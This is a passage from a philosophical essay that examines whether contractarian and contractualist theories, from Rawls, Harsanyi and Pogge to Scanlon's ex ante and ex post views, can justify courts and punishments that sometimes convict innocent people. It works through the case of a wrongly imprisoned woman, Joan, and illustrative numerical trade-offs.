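Rawls himself would not compare individual victims in this way, because he judges institutions from a small number of representative positions. He supposes that each person holds two of them, one as an equal citizen and one defined by income and wealth. Race or sex can add another where basic rights depend on it. These positions are starting places that shape people's prospects from birth, and "falsely convicted person" is not among them. Rawls assesses public order from the position of the equal citizen because everyone has an interest in it. For that citizen, courts bring a large gain in safety and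 a small risk of false conviction.

Rawls leaves out narrower positions partly for a practical reason. If dairy farmers and wheat farmers could each judge institutions by their own interests, nobody could order so many claims. He gives the example of free trade, which may temporarily harm workers in a particular industry. Free trade is justified if it benefits equal citizens or the least advantaged, and the workers have to accept the result because they agreed to judge from the general positions.

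This explains why the cautious rule need not forbid punishment, but it is a weaker justification to offer Joan. Rawls sets the narrower positions aside because he assumes that people generally enter them voluntarily. A weaver who loses her job to cheap imports at least chose to be a weaver, but Joan did not choose to be a convict, and the police took her to prison by force. The representative citizen's prospects are also a kind of average, in which four years of Joan's life count only as a slightly higher risk for everybody, and contractarians usually object when utilitarians average harms in this way.

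Other theorists have adapted the original position so that its parties consider the prisoner's interests. Matravers applies it to criminal justice, though he thinks Rawls did not intend it to settle such questions. His parties do not know how likely they are to face punishment, whether because of their disposition, their circumstances or the system's mistakes. They therefore choose a criminal law with protections, including equal legal rights and efforts to remove the causes of crime. In *Legitimate Punishment in Liberal Democracy*, the legal scholar Sharon Dolovich has her parties consider that they may become victims of crime or prisoners. They would allow no punishment more severe than necessary to have an appreciable deterrent effect on serious crime. Her principle concerns offenders, but it would also shorten the sentences of innocent prisoners.

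Vilhauer (2024), in *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation*, sets a harder test by asking what people would accept if they assumed that they themselves would be convicted. He wants a justification of punishment that would work even if nobody had free will, so he cannot say that criminals deserve prison. He argues that people would still agree to imprison violent criminals if prison were better than life without law but unpleasant enough to prevent a return to lawlessness.

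This test suits Joan's case unusually well because it does not depend on the prisoner's guilt. It also counts against prisons where inmates routinely attack each other, since they are not much better than lawlessness. But a comparison with lawlessness can only justify having courts of some kind. Joan may agree that she would be worse off without any courts and still ask why hers did not require stronger evidence.

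### Choosing by the average

The economist John Harsanyi also thought that people should judge institutions as if they did not know who they would be, an idea he used before Rawls did. But he thought it irrational to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin she would have to stay in New York however safe the plane is and however much she wants the job, and anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street.

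Harsanyi's chooser supposes she has an equal chance of being each of the *n* people in a society. If their levels of welfare are *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ, her expected welfare is their average, (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, so she prefers whichever institutions make the average highest.

Suppose that a murder victim loses 100 units of welfare and a falsely imprisoned person loses 40. In the town without courts, the average loss is (5,000 × 100)/100,000 = 5 units. With courts, it is (500 × 100 + 20 × 40)/100,000 = 0.508 units. The courts would be worth having even if the tax to fund them reduced each resident's welfare by another unit. The innocent prisoners account for only 0.008 units of the average loss, so they have little effect on the choice.

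On this view, Joan would have taken a very good bet that turned out badly. But the chooser would also take other bets. If weaker rules of evidence put 180 more innocent people in prison and prevented 100 murders, total welfare would rise by 10,000 − 7,200 = 2,800 units, and the chooser would vote for the weaker rules. In *Three Problems with Contractarian-Consequentialist Ways of Assessing Social Institutions*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge objects that this reasoning could support much harsher practices.

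Rawls replies to Harsanyi that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities. They cannot even list the societies they might live in, and they have to choose principles that will seem reasonable to their descendants. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If you can choose between getting $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and getting $100 if he does not, your choice reveals which outcome you think is at least as likely. A person who follows maximin acts as if she were almost certain to end up in the worst position, which she has no good reason to believe. Harsanyi adds that everyone except the worst off could complain that an ancestor had given the worst off too much priority.

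Rawls and Harsanyi disagree much less about courts than about first principles, because people choosing trial rules have some idea of the risks. Rawls tells these people to consider how likely officials are to interfere wrongly with their freedom, which is close to Harsanyi's method, except that it considers liberty instead of welfare.

People may still differ about which risks are worth taking. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the dispute to continuity, the assumption that, however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth taking to get a good outcome instead of a middling one. The natural Rawlsian reply is that some losses are so bad that no chance of them is small enough. Daskal thinks this reply fails to support Rawls's rule about economic inequality, though it might support part of his principle of equal liberty.

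Even someone who accepted the reply would want courts. Murder and long false imprisonment are presumably both losses of this kind, so she would want the lowest combined chance of suffering either. In the example, that chance is 520 in 100,000 with courts and 5,000 in 100,000 without them. She would accept some extra false convictions if they prevented a larger number of murders, but would not accept even one to save money.

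### An agreement that nobody made

Even if everyone would have accepted the courts, Joan never actually did. Dworkin argues in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual agreement is a reason to hold people to it, even if some of them misjudged their own interests, but the fact that they would have agreed gives no such reason.

In one of Dworkin's examples, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the pack is a card short. One player wants to carry on because he knows he is going to win. Another tells him that he would have agreed to abandon the hand if someone had raised the possibility before the game. Dworkin thinks this is just a way of saying that abandoning the hand is so obviously fair that only someone with a stake in the matter would object. If the first player can show that abandoning the hand is unfair, he doesn't also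 have to answer the claim that he would have agreed to it.

What a person would have agreed to is sometimes not even a sign of what is fair. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, and on Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. A court should not force you to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin distinguishes a person's antecedent interest, which depends on what she knows when she chooses, from her actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Betting on the horse with the best odds may be in my antecedent interest even if the horse loses. Having courts was in Joan's antecedent interest before the robbery, but Dworkin would deny that this makes it fair to enforce the choice she would have made then against her later, when she knows much more.

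But Joan's case differs from the sale of the painting. On Wednesday, everyone can know what the painting is worth, whereas when Joan is sentenced, only she and the real robber know that she is innocent. The court cannot distinguish her from guilty defendants who also claim to be innocent. Once the robber confesses, nobody would keep Joan in prison on the ground that she would once have accepted the risk. For the four years before that, though, Dworkin's objection describes her position well. Other people are holding her to a choice she would have made only because she did not know what was coming.

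As Dworkin acknowledges, Rawls claims only that the imaginary agreement reflects convictions she already holds or could come to hold, not that it binds her. Matravers, following the philosopher Samuel Freeman, describes the contract as a form of reasoning that anyone can take up at any time. On this reading, the original position, like the appeal to agreement in the poker game, draws attention to reasons that hold whether or not anyone agreed.

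Joan can test those reasons by proposing a different rule. She cannot reasonably ask the courts to acquit everyone who knows they are innocent, because guilty people would claim to know it too. But she could propose that no court convict anyone on the word of a single eyewitness. That rule would have saved her, but it would also free robbers whom one witness had correctly identified. Some of them would go on to injure other people, who would have complaints of their own. If the existing rule is better, it is because of facts like these, not because Joan would hypothetically have agreed to it.

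Dworkin also suspects that the veil of ignorance does more than prevent people from rigging the rules in their own favour, since it makes them more cautious. People can reject riskier principles without a veil if those principles are plainly unfair, but otherwise something else has to justify the ignorance. A rich man who lives behind high walls has little to fear from criminals, so he might prefer courts that hardly ever convict. A Rawlsian would say that he should not press this preference when poorer people would suffer the resulting crime. That seems right, but the veil cannot prove this moral judgement, because the judgement is built into its design.

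### Whether the victim could keep the agreement

Agreement matters more in Rawls's argument about what he calls the strains of commitment. People who make an agreement in good faith must believe they could keep it even if the worst happened, unlike a gambler who intends to back out if he loses. Because the choice of principles is permanent, the parties should refuse any principle that might lead to an outcome they could not accept. Rawls uses this argument against the principle of average utility, which could require some people to accept worse prospects for their whole lives so that others can have more.

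It seems to count against fallible courts as well. To keep the agreement, Joan would have to go on supporting the courts from her cell while knowing she was innocent. Rawls recommends his principles partly because nobody who adopts them risks having to "acquiesce in a loss of freedom" over a lifetime for the greater good of others. Joan's loss is shorter, but an innocent person serving a life sentence could say that she has to accept exactly such a loss.

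Rawls allows that the parties would have to set the problem aside if every option carried similar risks. The choice between having courts and having none is such a case, since without courts people would lose their freedom and their lives to one another. One might object that Joan is expected to approve of the system that imprisoned her, while nobody expects a murder victim to approve of the murder. But if courts were more cautious about convicting, a widow whose husband was killed by an acquitted robber would face a similar demand. She would have to accept that the acquittal followed from good rules.

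The exception does not cover everything that courts do. The parties may doubt that anyone could stand by an agreement that led to her own mistaken execution, but they have an alternative, because a society can give up executions and keep its courts. They also have an alternative to very long prison sentences where shorter ones would deter about as well. The strains of commitment are therefore a better argument against severe punishments than against punishment itself.

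Much also depends on what keeping the agreement requires. Nobody could promise to believe a false verdict about herself. But if citizens only have to obey the law, Joan can protest her innocence and appeal as often as the rules allow. Perhaps she only has to be able to say, after her release, that she would still want courts with roughly the same rules. Whether most innocent prisoners could say this is a psychological question, which Rawls's parties would have to answer from general knowledge alone. The parties would have more reason to be confident if the agreement included a serious effort to find mistakes and some provision for the people harmed by those mistakes.

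## Whether agreement in advance would permit too much

People behind a veil of ignorance accept courts that will convict some innocent defendants, because life without courts would be more dangerous. The same reasoning might lead them to accept courts that convict many more innocent defendants and punish them far more harshly. Pogge set out this objection in 1995 in *Three Problems with Contractarian-Consequentialist Ways of Assessing Social Institutions*. He directs it at any theory that judges institutions from the standpoint of a prospective participant, someone who is about to enter a society and wants the best possible prospects there. Rawls's parties and Harsanyi's chooser are both prospective participants.

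A prospective participant does not care how she comes to be harmed. If a mistaken execution is no worse for her than a fatal car crash, she should accept a small risk of mistaken execution in exchange for a larger reduction in the risk of a fatal crash. Pogge thinks this reasoning would change how the law defines offences, how the police catch suspects and how severely courts punish. A prospective participant would accept strict liability and weaker standards of evidence wherever these reduced her total risk of harm. Pogge then combines these changes and imagines an offence that requires no proof of fault and carries the death penalty.

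Milder versions of such laws already exist. Pogge mentions American racketeering law, under which a person's punishment can be much heavier because of circumstances they neither knew about nor controlled.

### Executing drunk drivers

Pogge gives figures for drunk driving. About 43,000 people died on American roads each year in the early 1990s, roughly half of them in accidents that involved a drunk driver or pedestrian. Drink did not cause all of those accidents, but the lowest estimate he found was that 10,000 more people a year would survive if nobody drove drunk. At that rate, an American's chance of dying because of drunk driving is about 1 in 400 over seventy years.

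Suppose the state began to execute drunk drivers. Most people who drive home from a bar could get home some other way, so the threat might work well. In an invented example, the threat halves the lifetime risk of death from drunk driving, from 0.25 to 0.125 per cent, but creates a 0.01 per cent risk of being executed despite having been sober. A prospective participant who is sure she will never drive drunk gains 0.125 percentage points of safety and gives up 0.01. If she might drive drunk, she must also count the executions of guilty people. The table uses an assumed figure of 50 of these for every 100,000 people.

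| Deaths per 100,000 people over a lifetime | Present law | Death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Killed because of drunk driving | 250 | 125 |
| Executed although sober | 0 | 10 |
| Executed and guilty | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 250 | 185 |

Fewer people die under the harsher law, so someone who knows nothing about herself and wants to stay alive will choose it. The comparison is generous to drunk drivers, because it treats the execution of a guilty driver as being as bad as the death of an innocent person on the road. Pogge observes that giving more weight to innocent lives would support a higher rate of execution. He also allows that drivers with little left to lose might kill the officers who stop them, but on the table's figures they would have to kill 65 officers to cancel the benefit.

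A contractarian could reply that heavy fines or devices that stop a drunk person from starting a car would save nearly as many lives. That is probably true, and a prospective participant would then prefer these measures to executions. But her only objection to the executions would be that something else works about as well. Most people would think it wrong to execute drunk drivers even if nothing else did. Pogge thinks that American penalties for grave and repeated drunk driving should have been significantly heavier than they were, so he is not simply against severity.

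Rawls tried to avoid such conclusions by requiring that penalties under his strict liability law not be too severe. Pogge asks where this limit comes from. If only the death penalty could prevent a civil war, a representative citizen who wanted the best protection for her life might well choose it.

Pogge's *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice* (2004) traces the problem to theories that consider how institutions affect people but not how they treat them. As recipients of harm, people may not care whether an official or a criminal inflicts it. But as citizens they also take part in imposing the institutions on one another, and in that role they give more weight to harms that officials inflict in their name than to harms that officials fail to prevent. Pogge thinks an adequate theory of justice must balance the two perspectives.

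He does not say there how much more the official harms should count. In the invented example, the law saves 125 people on the roads and executes 10 who were sober. If only those 10 executions count against it, each would have to be more than 12.5 times as bad as a death on the road for the law to be wrong. If the executions of the 50 guilty drivers count as well, each execution would have to be only slightly more than twice as bad. So Pogge's diagnosis explains why people are reluctant to accept the law, but it would still permit the law if the benefits were large enough.

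Li's *Contractualism and Punishment* endorses a related criticism from Scanlon. Contractarians start from the attractive idea that institutions must be justifiable to everyone they affect. Rawls and Harsanyi then assume that whatever would best serve a self-interested person behind a veil of ignorance is justifiable to everyone, which does not follow. The sober driver facing execution can reject the law even if it gave her better odds at birth.

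### The case for more convictions

Some writers accept part of the conclusion and think that courts should convict on weaker evidence. One of them, the American philosopher Larry Laudan, believed that lawyers worry too much about false convictions and too little about false acquittals. *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent* (Laudan, 2015) reports that about 232,000 people whom American police arrested for violent crimes in 2008 were not convicted of them. Only about 15,000 of these people had gone to trial. The conventional view is that most defendants whom juries acquit are guilty, because prosecutors would not have tried them without a strong chance of winning.

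Laudan compared an ordinary citizen's risk of suffering a violent crime with her risk of being falsely convicted. The first risk is much higher, and he thought violent crime also did more harm in total, so he wanted a considerably lower standard of proof. This fits the earlier calculation, which treated a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal and so set the threshold for convicting at 91 per cent. If guilty people often injure others after being acquitted, ten may be too high. The threshold falls to 67 per cent if a false conviction is only twice as bad, and to 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad.

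He also proposed a lower standard of proof for people with long criminal records, since they are the most likely to offend again. A prospective participant might welcome this. But innocent people with records already run a higher risk of conviction, as Ronald Cotton did, and a lower standard would raise that risk.

A more basic fault in Laudan's comparison is that his figure for the risk of violence includes crimes by people whom the police never caught or whom no court had yet tried. A prospective participant needs to know how much crime a lower standard would prevent, and it could not prevent those crimes, except perhaps by deterring some people. For most of the roughly 217,000 people who avoided a trial, a lower standard would have had only an indirect effect, by encouraging prosecutors to pursue weaker cases. *Laudan's Error* disputes his claim that the reasonable doubt standard is the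 reason so many guilty people are acquitted.

Critics also think that Laudan underestimated the harm of false convictions. When a court convicts the wrong person, the police usually stop looking for the real offender. The robber in Joan's case was free for the four years she spent in prison, so society suffered the effects of a false acquittal as well as a false conviction. These are good reasons to distrust Laudan's figures, but they do not refute his method. Someone who relied on them alone would have to lower the standard of proof if better figures supported him.

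The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Preponderance of the Evidence* that criminal courts should convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. He imagines a murder trial in which the jury acquits a defendant who is probably guilty, but not beyond reasonable doubt. The victim's father then draws a gun, and a bailiff could save the defendant by shooting the father. Caplan finds it bizarre that the bailiff should kill a man who is probably not a murderer to save one who probably is. But the bailiff has a reason that the court lacked, because shooting the father would prevent a killing. One may use force against an attacker without first deciding whether his target committed an earlier crime, so the example does little to show how much proof punishment requires.

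The social theorist Ernest van den Haag defended the death penalty in a similar way. In *The Ultimate Punishment* (1986), he pointed out that trucking and construction also kill innocent bystanders, and that people continue with them because the advantages outweigh the losses. He also thought a government didn't have to be sure that executions deter murder. He would rather risk executing murderers without deterring anyone than risk sparing them when executions would have saved innocent people.

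Van den Haag's bet looks different once the condemned include innocent people. Gross and colleagues estimate that about 4 in every 100 people sentenced to death are innocent, so 100 executions would kill about 4 innocent people. If only innocent lives count, those executions would need to prevent just over four murders to be worthwhile. That isn't a demanding requirement, but nobody knows whether they meet it. Finkelstein (2006), in *A Contractarian Argument Against the Death Penalty*, mentions research suggesting that each execution prevents eighteen murders, and a critique by the economists John Donohue and Justin Wolfers, who think executions are too rare for their effect to stand out from ordinary changes in the murder rate. She also cites a study that found more homicides in New York in the months after executions. If executions might cause murders as well as prevent them, the mere possibility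 that they deter murder is no reason to carry them out.

The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman regularly debated van den Haag, including in a 1990 exchange on Blackstone's ten-to-one saying. In an earlier reply on the death penalty, Reiman argued that van den Haag's reasoning would also justify torturing murderers, since many people fear torture more than a quick death. He regarded giving up executions, like giving up torture, as an advance in civilisation. Yet he allowed that society might have to execute murderers if this were clearly a better deterrent than life in prison, so his opposition too depends partly on how many lives executions would save. Finkelstein thinks he concedes too much, because a surgeon may not kill one healthy person for organs that would save eight others.

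### A conflict between two liberties

Rawls can also reply to Pogge by appealing to the priority of liberty. Because people behind the veil may restrict a basic liberty only to protect liberty, they could not lower the standard of proof to save money on trials.

This priority does not obviously rule out the execution of drunk drivers. As Pogge points out, Rawls counts freedom from physical assault as a basic liberty, so the state would be restricting one liberty to protect another. Rawls allows this elsewhere, and thinks it could even be just to give educated citizens extra votes if this improved government enough to make uneducated citizens' other liberties sufficiently secure. The priority rule limits what the parties may weigh, but they still have to weigh a defendant's freedom from false conviction against other people's freedom from attack.

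Perhaps the parties could avoid doing so by setting a threshold. If American roads are already safe enough for everyone's right to bodily integrity to count as secure, there is no need to make them safer by restricting defendants' rights. Pogge replies that someone has to justify the threshold, and that the parties can do this only by deciding how much crime to tolerate for the sake of fair trials. Moreover, if the invented 1 in 400 risk of death on the road leaves a person's life secure, the invented 1 in 10,000 risk of mistaken execution presumably does too. Both laws then meet the threshold, and the priority of liberty favours neither.

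In *Political Liberalism* (1993) Rawls added that a liberty's importance depends on how far it protects two capacities, a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a conception of a good life. This test may help with some conflicts, such as between political speech and advertising, but it cannot be used to rank a road death against an execution, because both destroy these capacities completely.

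A Rawlsian might answer that a right to a fair trial is more than a low risk of false conviction. Lowering the standard of proof takes an important protection away from everyone, while failing to catch a drunk driver does not take away anyone's liberty. Many people do regard such protections as fixed, including the rule against trying someone twice for the same offence. This answer is attractive, but it relies on the citizen's point of view, which Pogge says Rawls left out. Parties who care only about how their own lives will go have no reason to treat a harm by the state differently from an equal harm by a stranger.

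### Whether the punished person still benefits

Finkelstein, working in the tradition of Hobbes and Gauthier, keeps the idea of agreement but changes what a person must gain from it. Her parties are actual people entering adulthood, and she infers their consent from their staying in a society, accepting its benefits and taking part in its politics. Each must believe that the system of punishment will make her better off however her life turns out. Good odds of a benefit are not enough, because Finkelstein thinks that rational people refuse to gamble when they choose the basic rules of their society.

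Finkelstein illustrates this with a Kidney Society, whose members agree that if one of them loses both kidneys, a lottery will determine who must give up one of theirs. Joining may improve everyone's chances of survival. But a member who loses the lottery must give up a kidney, by force if necessary, and if she never needs one herself, she would have been better off outside the society. Finkelstein concludes that rational people would not adopt such a lottery as one of society's basic rules, because each of them could turn out to be that member.

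The death penalty fails the test in a similar way. Its benefit is that it makes people's lives more secure, but the person executed loses her life. She would have gained overall only if the penalty had earlier deterred someone from murdering her, and she cannot count on that. Finkelstein thinks the parties would reject the death penalty even if each execution prevented eight murders.

Finkelstein's main argument assumes that courts never execute an innocent person, so she has to answer the objection that anyone can avoid execution by not committing murder. She replies that people cannot be certain what they will do later in life, and that they want to limit the state's power over them in case the threat does not deter them. This reply seems a little strained, but she doesn't need it if courts make mistakes, since Joan could not have escaped conviction by obeying the law. In a footnote, Finkelstein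 says that even a small chance of error gives the parties an obvious reason to reject executions.

She does not think prison fails the test. Prisoners keep their bodies intact and can continue some of their plans. They can challenge their convictions, and later benefits can compensate them. This is plausible for Joan, who will be free for most of her life, but less so for someone who enters prison at 20 and dies there at 70, still protesting her innocence.

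Finkelstein's comparison against the death penalty could also rule out long sentences. She admits that even a person facing execution would be better off than in a state of nature, where life would be insecure from the start. To rule out execution, she instead compares it with the next most severe penalty and asks whether the extra deterrence is worth the extra loss. But the parties can compare life imprisonment with thirty years in the same way, and thirty years with twenty. An innocent prisoner gains nothing from the last ten years of her sentence unless the prospect of those years stopped someone from harming her.

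Applied consistently, this test seems to forbid long imprisonment, and it may forbid the sixth year of Joan's sentence too. Finkelstein could stop the series of comparisons by saying that death is special because life is necessary for every other good. But a law that gives up some deterrence also gambles with people's lives. If the death penalty really would have prevented eight murders, the eight victims could say that they lost everything because the state did not use it.

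### Parties who know that they will stand accused

Vilhauer has the parties assume that they will certainly be targets of the criminal justice system, so they cannot hope to escape punishment. In earlier work he gave them an equal chance of being prisoners or victims of crime. He sees these as the two candidates for the worst position under the system, and anything that helps one group tends to harm the other. He argues for the change on the grounds that the state intends the harm it does to prisoners but only fails to prevent the harm that criminals do, and intended harm needs an especially strong justification.

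Parties who expect a court to convict them accept only punishments that leave them better off than lawlessness would, so they reject the death penalty for any crime, however well it deters. They accept fines for non-violent crimes and prison for violent ones, and they also require the state to spend heavily on jobs, education and voluntary therapy so that fewer people commit crimes. They would therefore reject the law against drunk drivers in Pogge's example.

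Agreement in advance could still permit long imprisonment. Vilhauer is more concerned with prison conditions than with how long people stay. He wants education, meaningful work, excellent healthcare and regular visits, and he thinks American prisons are probably no better than lawlessness. A prisoner who remained dangerous could stay in a humane prison for life. Continual parole reviews should in principle release an innocent prisoner sooner, since she was never dangerous. In practice, parole boards often look for remorse, which Joan cannot honestly feel for a robbery she did not commit.

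For the standard of proof, Vilhauer instead assumes that the police will accuse the parties of a crime but no court has yet convicted them. The parties want a standard no lower than necessary to prevent lawlessness. Vilhauer believes that proof beyond reasonable doubt is such a standard. On the interpretations he cites, it requires near certainty, and he doubts that courts could convict enough people under an even stricter standard.

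This last step is doubtful. Order survives in many places where the police never solve most burglaries, and a court that convicted 70 per cent of guilty defendants instead of 90 per cent would not obviously cause a war of all against all. People who expected to be accused might therefore choose a much stricter standard of proof than existing courts use. That standard would have suited Joan, but the victims of the criminals it freed would have reason to complain.

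Vilhauer admits that he has not shown his system to be fair to potential victims. If the parties also considered potential victims' interests, he says, they might choose harsher prisons and a lower standard of proof. He claims only that we can be especially confident that his system is not unfair to the people it punishes. His test therefore avoids Pogge's conclusion by leaving out the interests of potential victims. If the parties considered those too, they would again have to decide how many false convictions to accept.

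### Comparing the complaints

Li drops the self-interested parties and uses a version of Scanlon's contractualism to argue that false convictions rule out the death penalty. In his version, an innocent prisoner can object to the full harm of execution, not only to the small risk of it that everyone shared. As evidence, he cites an estimate by the legal scholar Michael Risinger that 3.3 to 5 per cent of American convictions for capital rape-murder in the 1980s were false.

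Whether a rate of false convictions is acceptable also depends on how much the punishment harms an innocent person and how much it protects others. Li imagines that one in twenty convictions for careless driving is false. He does not think this would be a reason to abolish or reduce the fine, because fines help keep the roads safe and a mistaken one does little harm. The same rate is unacceptable for executions because the innocent person loses far more, nobody can reverse the mistake, and there is no good evidence that executions make others safer. Here Li relies on the criminologist Roger Hood, who found no reliable sign that the death penalty deters murder better than other punishments.

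This is a strong argument if Hood is right. An innocent person would then die for a benefit that nobody can detect, and no one else would have a comparable objection to abolition. Li also thinks that a false execution is much worse than a murder, which would seem to rule out executions even if they did deter murder. But unlike Scanlon, he allows many people's losses to outweigh one person's greater loss if the losses are close enough in seriousness, and he would let one stranger die to save 10,000 others from blindness. He could hardly deny that 10,000 murders would outweigh one false execution. So his argument does not rule out the death penalty if it prevents enough murders.

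For the same reason, Li's theory needs something more to rule out executing drunk drivers. Drunk drivers kill more people than the state would kill by executing sober people by mistake. Li can still object that drunk drivers do not deserve to die, since he holds that no one should be punished more than she deserves. But this limit on severity does not settle how much evidence a court should require before imposing a deserved penalty.

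Unlike Finkelstein and Vilhauer, Li asks directly whether long imprisonment is justifiable. He thinks life imprisonment for a murder one did not commit is probably about as bad as being murdered, and possibly worse. Because the harms are comparable, the right sentence length depends on how many people would suffer each. Suppose that 1,000 people are serving life sentences for murder and 40 of them are innocent. The state should shorten the sentences to 25 to 30 years if doing so would lead to 10 more murders, but not if it would lead to 200 more. Li sees no evidence that the increase would be large, so he favours the shorter sentences.

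However, this compares numbers of people when it should compare the years they lose. Replacing a life sentence with 25 years spares an innocent prisoner only the years after the twenty-fifth, while a murder victim loses all the years she had left. If the innocent prisoners would otherwise have spent another fifteen years in prison on average, the reform saves the 40 of them 600 years in total. Ten murder victims with forty years each left to live would lose 400. The reform may still be worthwhile, but the margin is much narrower than 40 against 10, particularly if a year of life is worth more than a year of freedom.

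Li does discuss marginal suffering when he turns to sentences below 25 years. He rejects terms of three to five years for murder as too weak a deterrent, and thinks anything from 10 to 30 years deserves serious consideration. He says we would need to know how many more murders each reduction would cause to narrow the range. That is very hard to measure, but at least Li's test makes the length of a murder sentence depend partly on how many of the people serving it are innocent.

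## Justifying a risky policy to each person, before or after the harm

Li lets an innocent prisoner object to the whole of her punishment, whereas a person behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would count only a small risk of being wrongly punished. Both try to justify the courts to each person, but Rawls imagines doing this before anyone has suffered, while Li imagines doing it afterward, when some of those people have been harmed. Scanlon's followers disagree about which approach is right. They mostly discuss vaccines and mines, but the choice matters for almost all public policies, because nearly all of them harm somebody.

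### How Scanlon's test works

Scanlon tests principles, which are general rules about how anyone may act in a certain kind of situation. To test one, you imagine that everybody adopts it and consider what life would be like in each position people would then occupy. You do the same for the alternatives, then compare the objections that people in these positions could raise.

The objections have to be personal, as Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. A person may object to what a principle does to her, but not to what it does to a group she belongs to or to its making the world worse overall. She also has to rely on what Scanlon calls generic reasons, which anyone in her position would have, such as avoiding bodily injury or keeping control over her own body. Joan can object to a trial rule as an innocent person in prison, but not as someone who finds confinement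 unusually hard.

Under Scanlon's greater burden principle, it is unreasonable to reject a rule because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Traffic lights delay me by a few minutes a day, but I can't reasonably object to them if people would die at the crossroads without them.

Small objections from different people never add up to a large one. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. The only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but each could object only to missing fifteen minutes of football, so the station should free Jones however many people are watching. One person's burdens do add up, so Jones's objection could include any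 lasting injury as well as the pain.

Scanlon does let numbers break ties. If a lifeguard can reach either one swimmer or five, each of the five can object that tossing a coin would treat her as if she were not there, since the lifeguard would also toss a coin to choose between the other four and the one. Critics such as Michael Otsuka reject this argument. A harder case for Scanlon is a choice between saving one person from death and saving a hundred from paralysis. The burdens are unequal, so there is no tie, and the test seems to require saving the one. Li avoided this result by letting losses add up when they are close enough in seriousness.

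### A vaccine that kills ten people in a million

Suppose an illness is about to infect a million people. Each will spend three weeks in bed and then recover. A vaccine would prevent the illness completely, but it kills one person in 100,000, and nobody can tell in advance who that will be. Officials must vaccinate everyone or no one. If they vaccinate everyone, about ten people will die.

On the ex ante view, a person's complaint against a policy is based on the risk she faced before anyone came to harm. If the people who die would otherwise have lived another forty years, each loses about 14,600 days. One chance in 100,000 of that loss is an expected loss of 0.146 days, or about three and a half hours. The illness keeps a person in bed for 21 days. Even if a day in bed is only a tenth as bad as losing a day of life, everyone has a much stronger complaint against withholding the vaccine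 than against giving it, so the ex ante view permits the programme.

On the ex post view, the complaint is the full harm that someone can be expected to suffer, with no discount for how unlikely each person is to suffer it. The chance that all million people survive is only about 1 in 22,000, so officials can be practically certain that someone will die. That person can complain of losing forty years of life. Without the programme, nobody would have a complaint greater than three weeks in bed, and the ex post view does not add together the complaints of a million people. It therefore forbids the programme, and would still forbid it if the illness lasted three months.

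### The case for judging in advance

Most people would vaccinate, and would also allow many other activities that the ex post view seems to rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man, Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits from cars every day. One morning a careful driver kills him while he walks his dog. Bob would have been better off if nobody had driven, and no one else would have lost as much from a ban as he lost from traffic. In a large population, flying and bridge building are also practically certain to kill someone. Elizabeth Ashford and several later writers therefore objected that Scanlon's original theory, which was ex post, would forbid much of ordinary life.

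Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many of the principles contractualists offer in place of adding up harms amount to adding them up under another name. The rest, she argues, work only for a few odd cases and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

Scanlon tried to meet this difficulty by requiring only a reasonable level of precaution. But a precaution is presumably unreasonable when it burdens other people too much, and on the ex post view no burden short of death is too much to ask if it prevents a death. A better reply is that driving and flying also save lives, so some people would die whether or not we allowed them. That may justify ambulances and bridges, but not a vaccine that carries a risk of death and only prevents an illness that keeps people in bed for three weeks.

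In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), the philosopher Aaron James describes a dilemma for contractualists. If people may object to actual outcomes, contractualists can hardly justify the risks that most public policies create. If people may object only to expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism would differ from simply adding up costs and benefits. James, Rahul Kumar and Johann Frick have defended ex ante versions of contractualism, which allow objections only to expected outcomes, and by 2013 Scanlon had accepted one, crediting Frick's work.

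Kumar measures a person's risk by how often the harm occurs in the general population. But some people share in a risk without sharing in the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts his case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life and dies when debris falls from an aeroplane. Jeb had a complaint even before the accident, since flying offered him only danger. One answer is that the principle at issue covers risky activities in general, and Jeb too benefits from living where people may pursue their own way of life. That seems fair to Jeb, but a principle this broad could excuse imposing almost any small risk on anyone.

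Frick's argument is more precise. A virus will kill a million children unless officials produce one of three vaccines. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, puts rough numbers on Frick's choice by counting a life in full health as 10, a life with one paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0:

| Vaccine | What it does | Largest loss, ex ante | Largest loss, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | Saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg | 2 | 2 |
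| Unreliable | Gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death | 0.01 | 10 |
| Selective | Works perfectly except for 1,000 children whom officials can name, all of whom die | 10 | 10 |

The ex ante view supports the unreliable vaccine, and the ex post view supports the partial one. Frick defends the unreliable vaccine by considering one child, Clara. A guardian who cared only about her would compare a certain 8 with an expected 9.99 and choose the unreliable vaccine. The same holds for every other child. Officials who choose the unreliable vaccine, unlike those who choose the partial one, can therefore tell each child, including those who later die, that they did what was best for her given what they knew.

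Frick thinks Clara would have no complaint if she took this gamble alone and lost, so it would be strange for her to have one merely because other children gambled too. An ex post theorist has to say that her complaint is stronger because someone else would have died if she had survived. According to Frick, this adds together the misfortunes of different people in different possible worlds, and contractualists are not supposed to add up misfortunes at all.

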